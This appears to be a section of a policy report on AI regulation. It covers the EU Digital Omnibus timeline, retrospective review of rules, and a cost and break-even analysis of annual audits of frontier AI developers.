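The EU published the final law on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that rules for high-risk uses such as employment and education will now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028. The law also bans additional uses of AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission estimated the savings from its own proposal, so its estimate does not show what the final version will save.

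### Reviews after a rule takes effect

Since 2011, an executive order has required US agencies to periodically review existing rules and identify any they should change or repeal, according to PolicyRisk. Such a review can correct a bad forecast, but only if someone has collected the necessary data.

The Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029, at most 17 months after the rules for high-risk products start in August 2028. If companies and regulators do not begin recording costs, faults and accidents before those rules start, the evaluators will have no baseline for comparison.

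### What a useful analysis would contain

An official analysis can still help with an exploratory measure, which a government adopts partly to find out whether it works. The table outlines such an analysis for annual audits of ten frontier developers. The costs come from the earlier audit example, and the break-even calculation assumes a 0.1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

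| Part of the analysis | What it would say |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Which audits developers already buy, and what other laws already require |
| Range of costs | $10.7 million a year with no delays; $54.5 million with expensive auditors and some delayed releases |
| Break-even figure | Audits must remove about 1 to 5 percent of the risk |
| Unquantified effects | Leaked secrets, false reassurance and the discovery of unfamiliar failures, with the likely direction of each |
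| Data to collect | Auditors' hours, days of delay, serious flaws found and the share fixed within 90 days |
| Dated review | A named office publishes the results three years after the first audits |

The review can also use the break-even figure as a test. With the scope and detection rates from the earlier audit example, developers would have to fix between 4 and 18 percent of the flaws that auditors report for the programme to pay for itself. If the annual risk were only 0.01 percent, they would have to fix at least 36 percent, and at the higher cost even fixing every reported flaw would not be enough.
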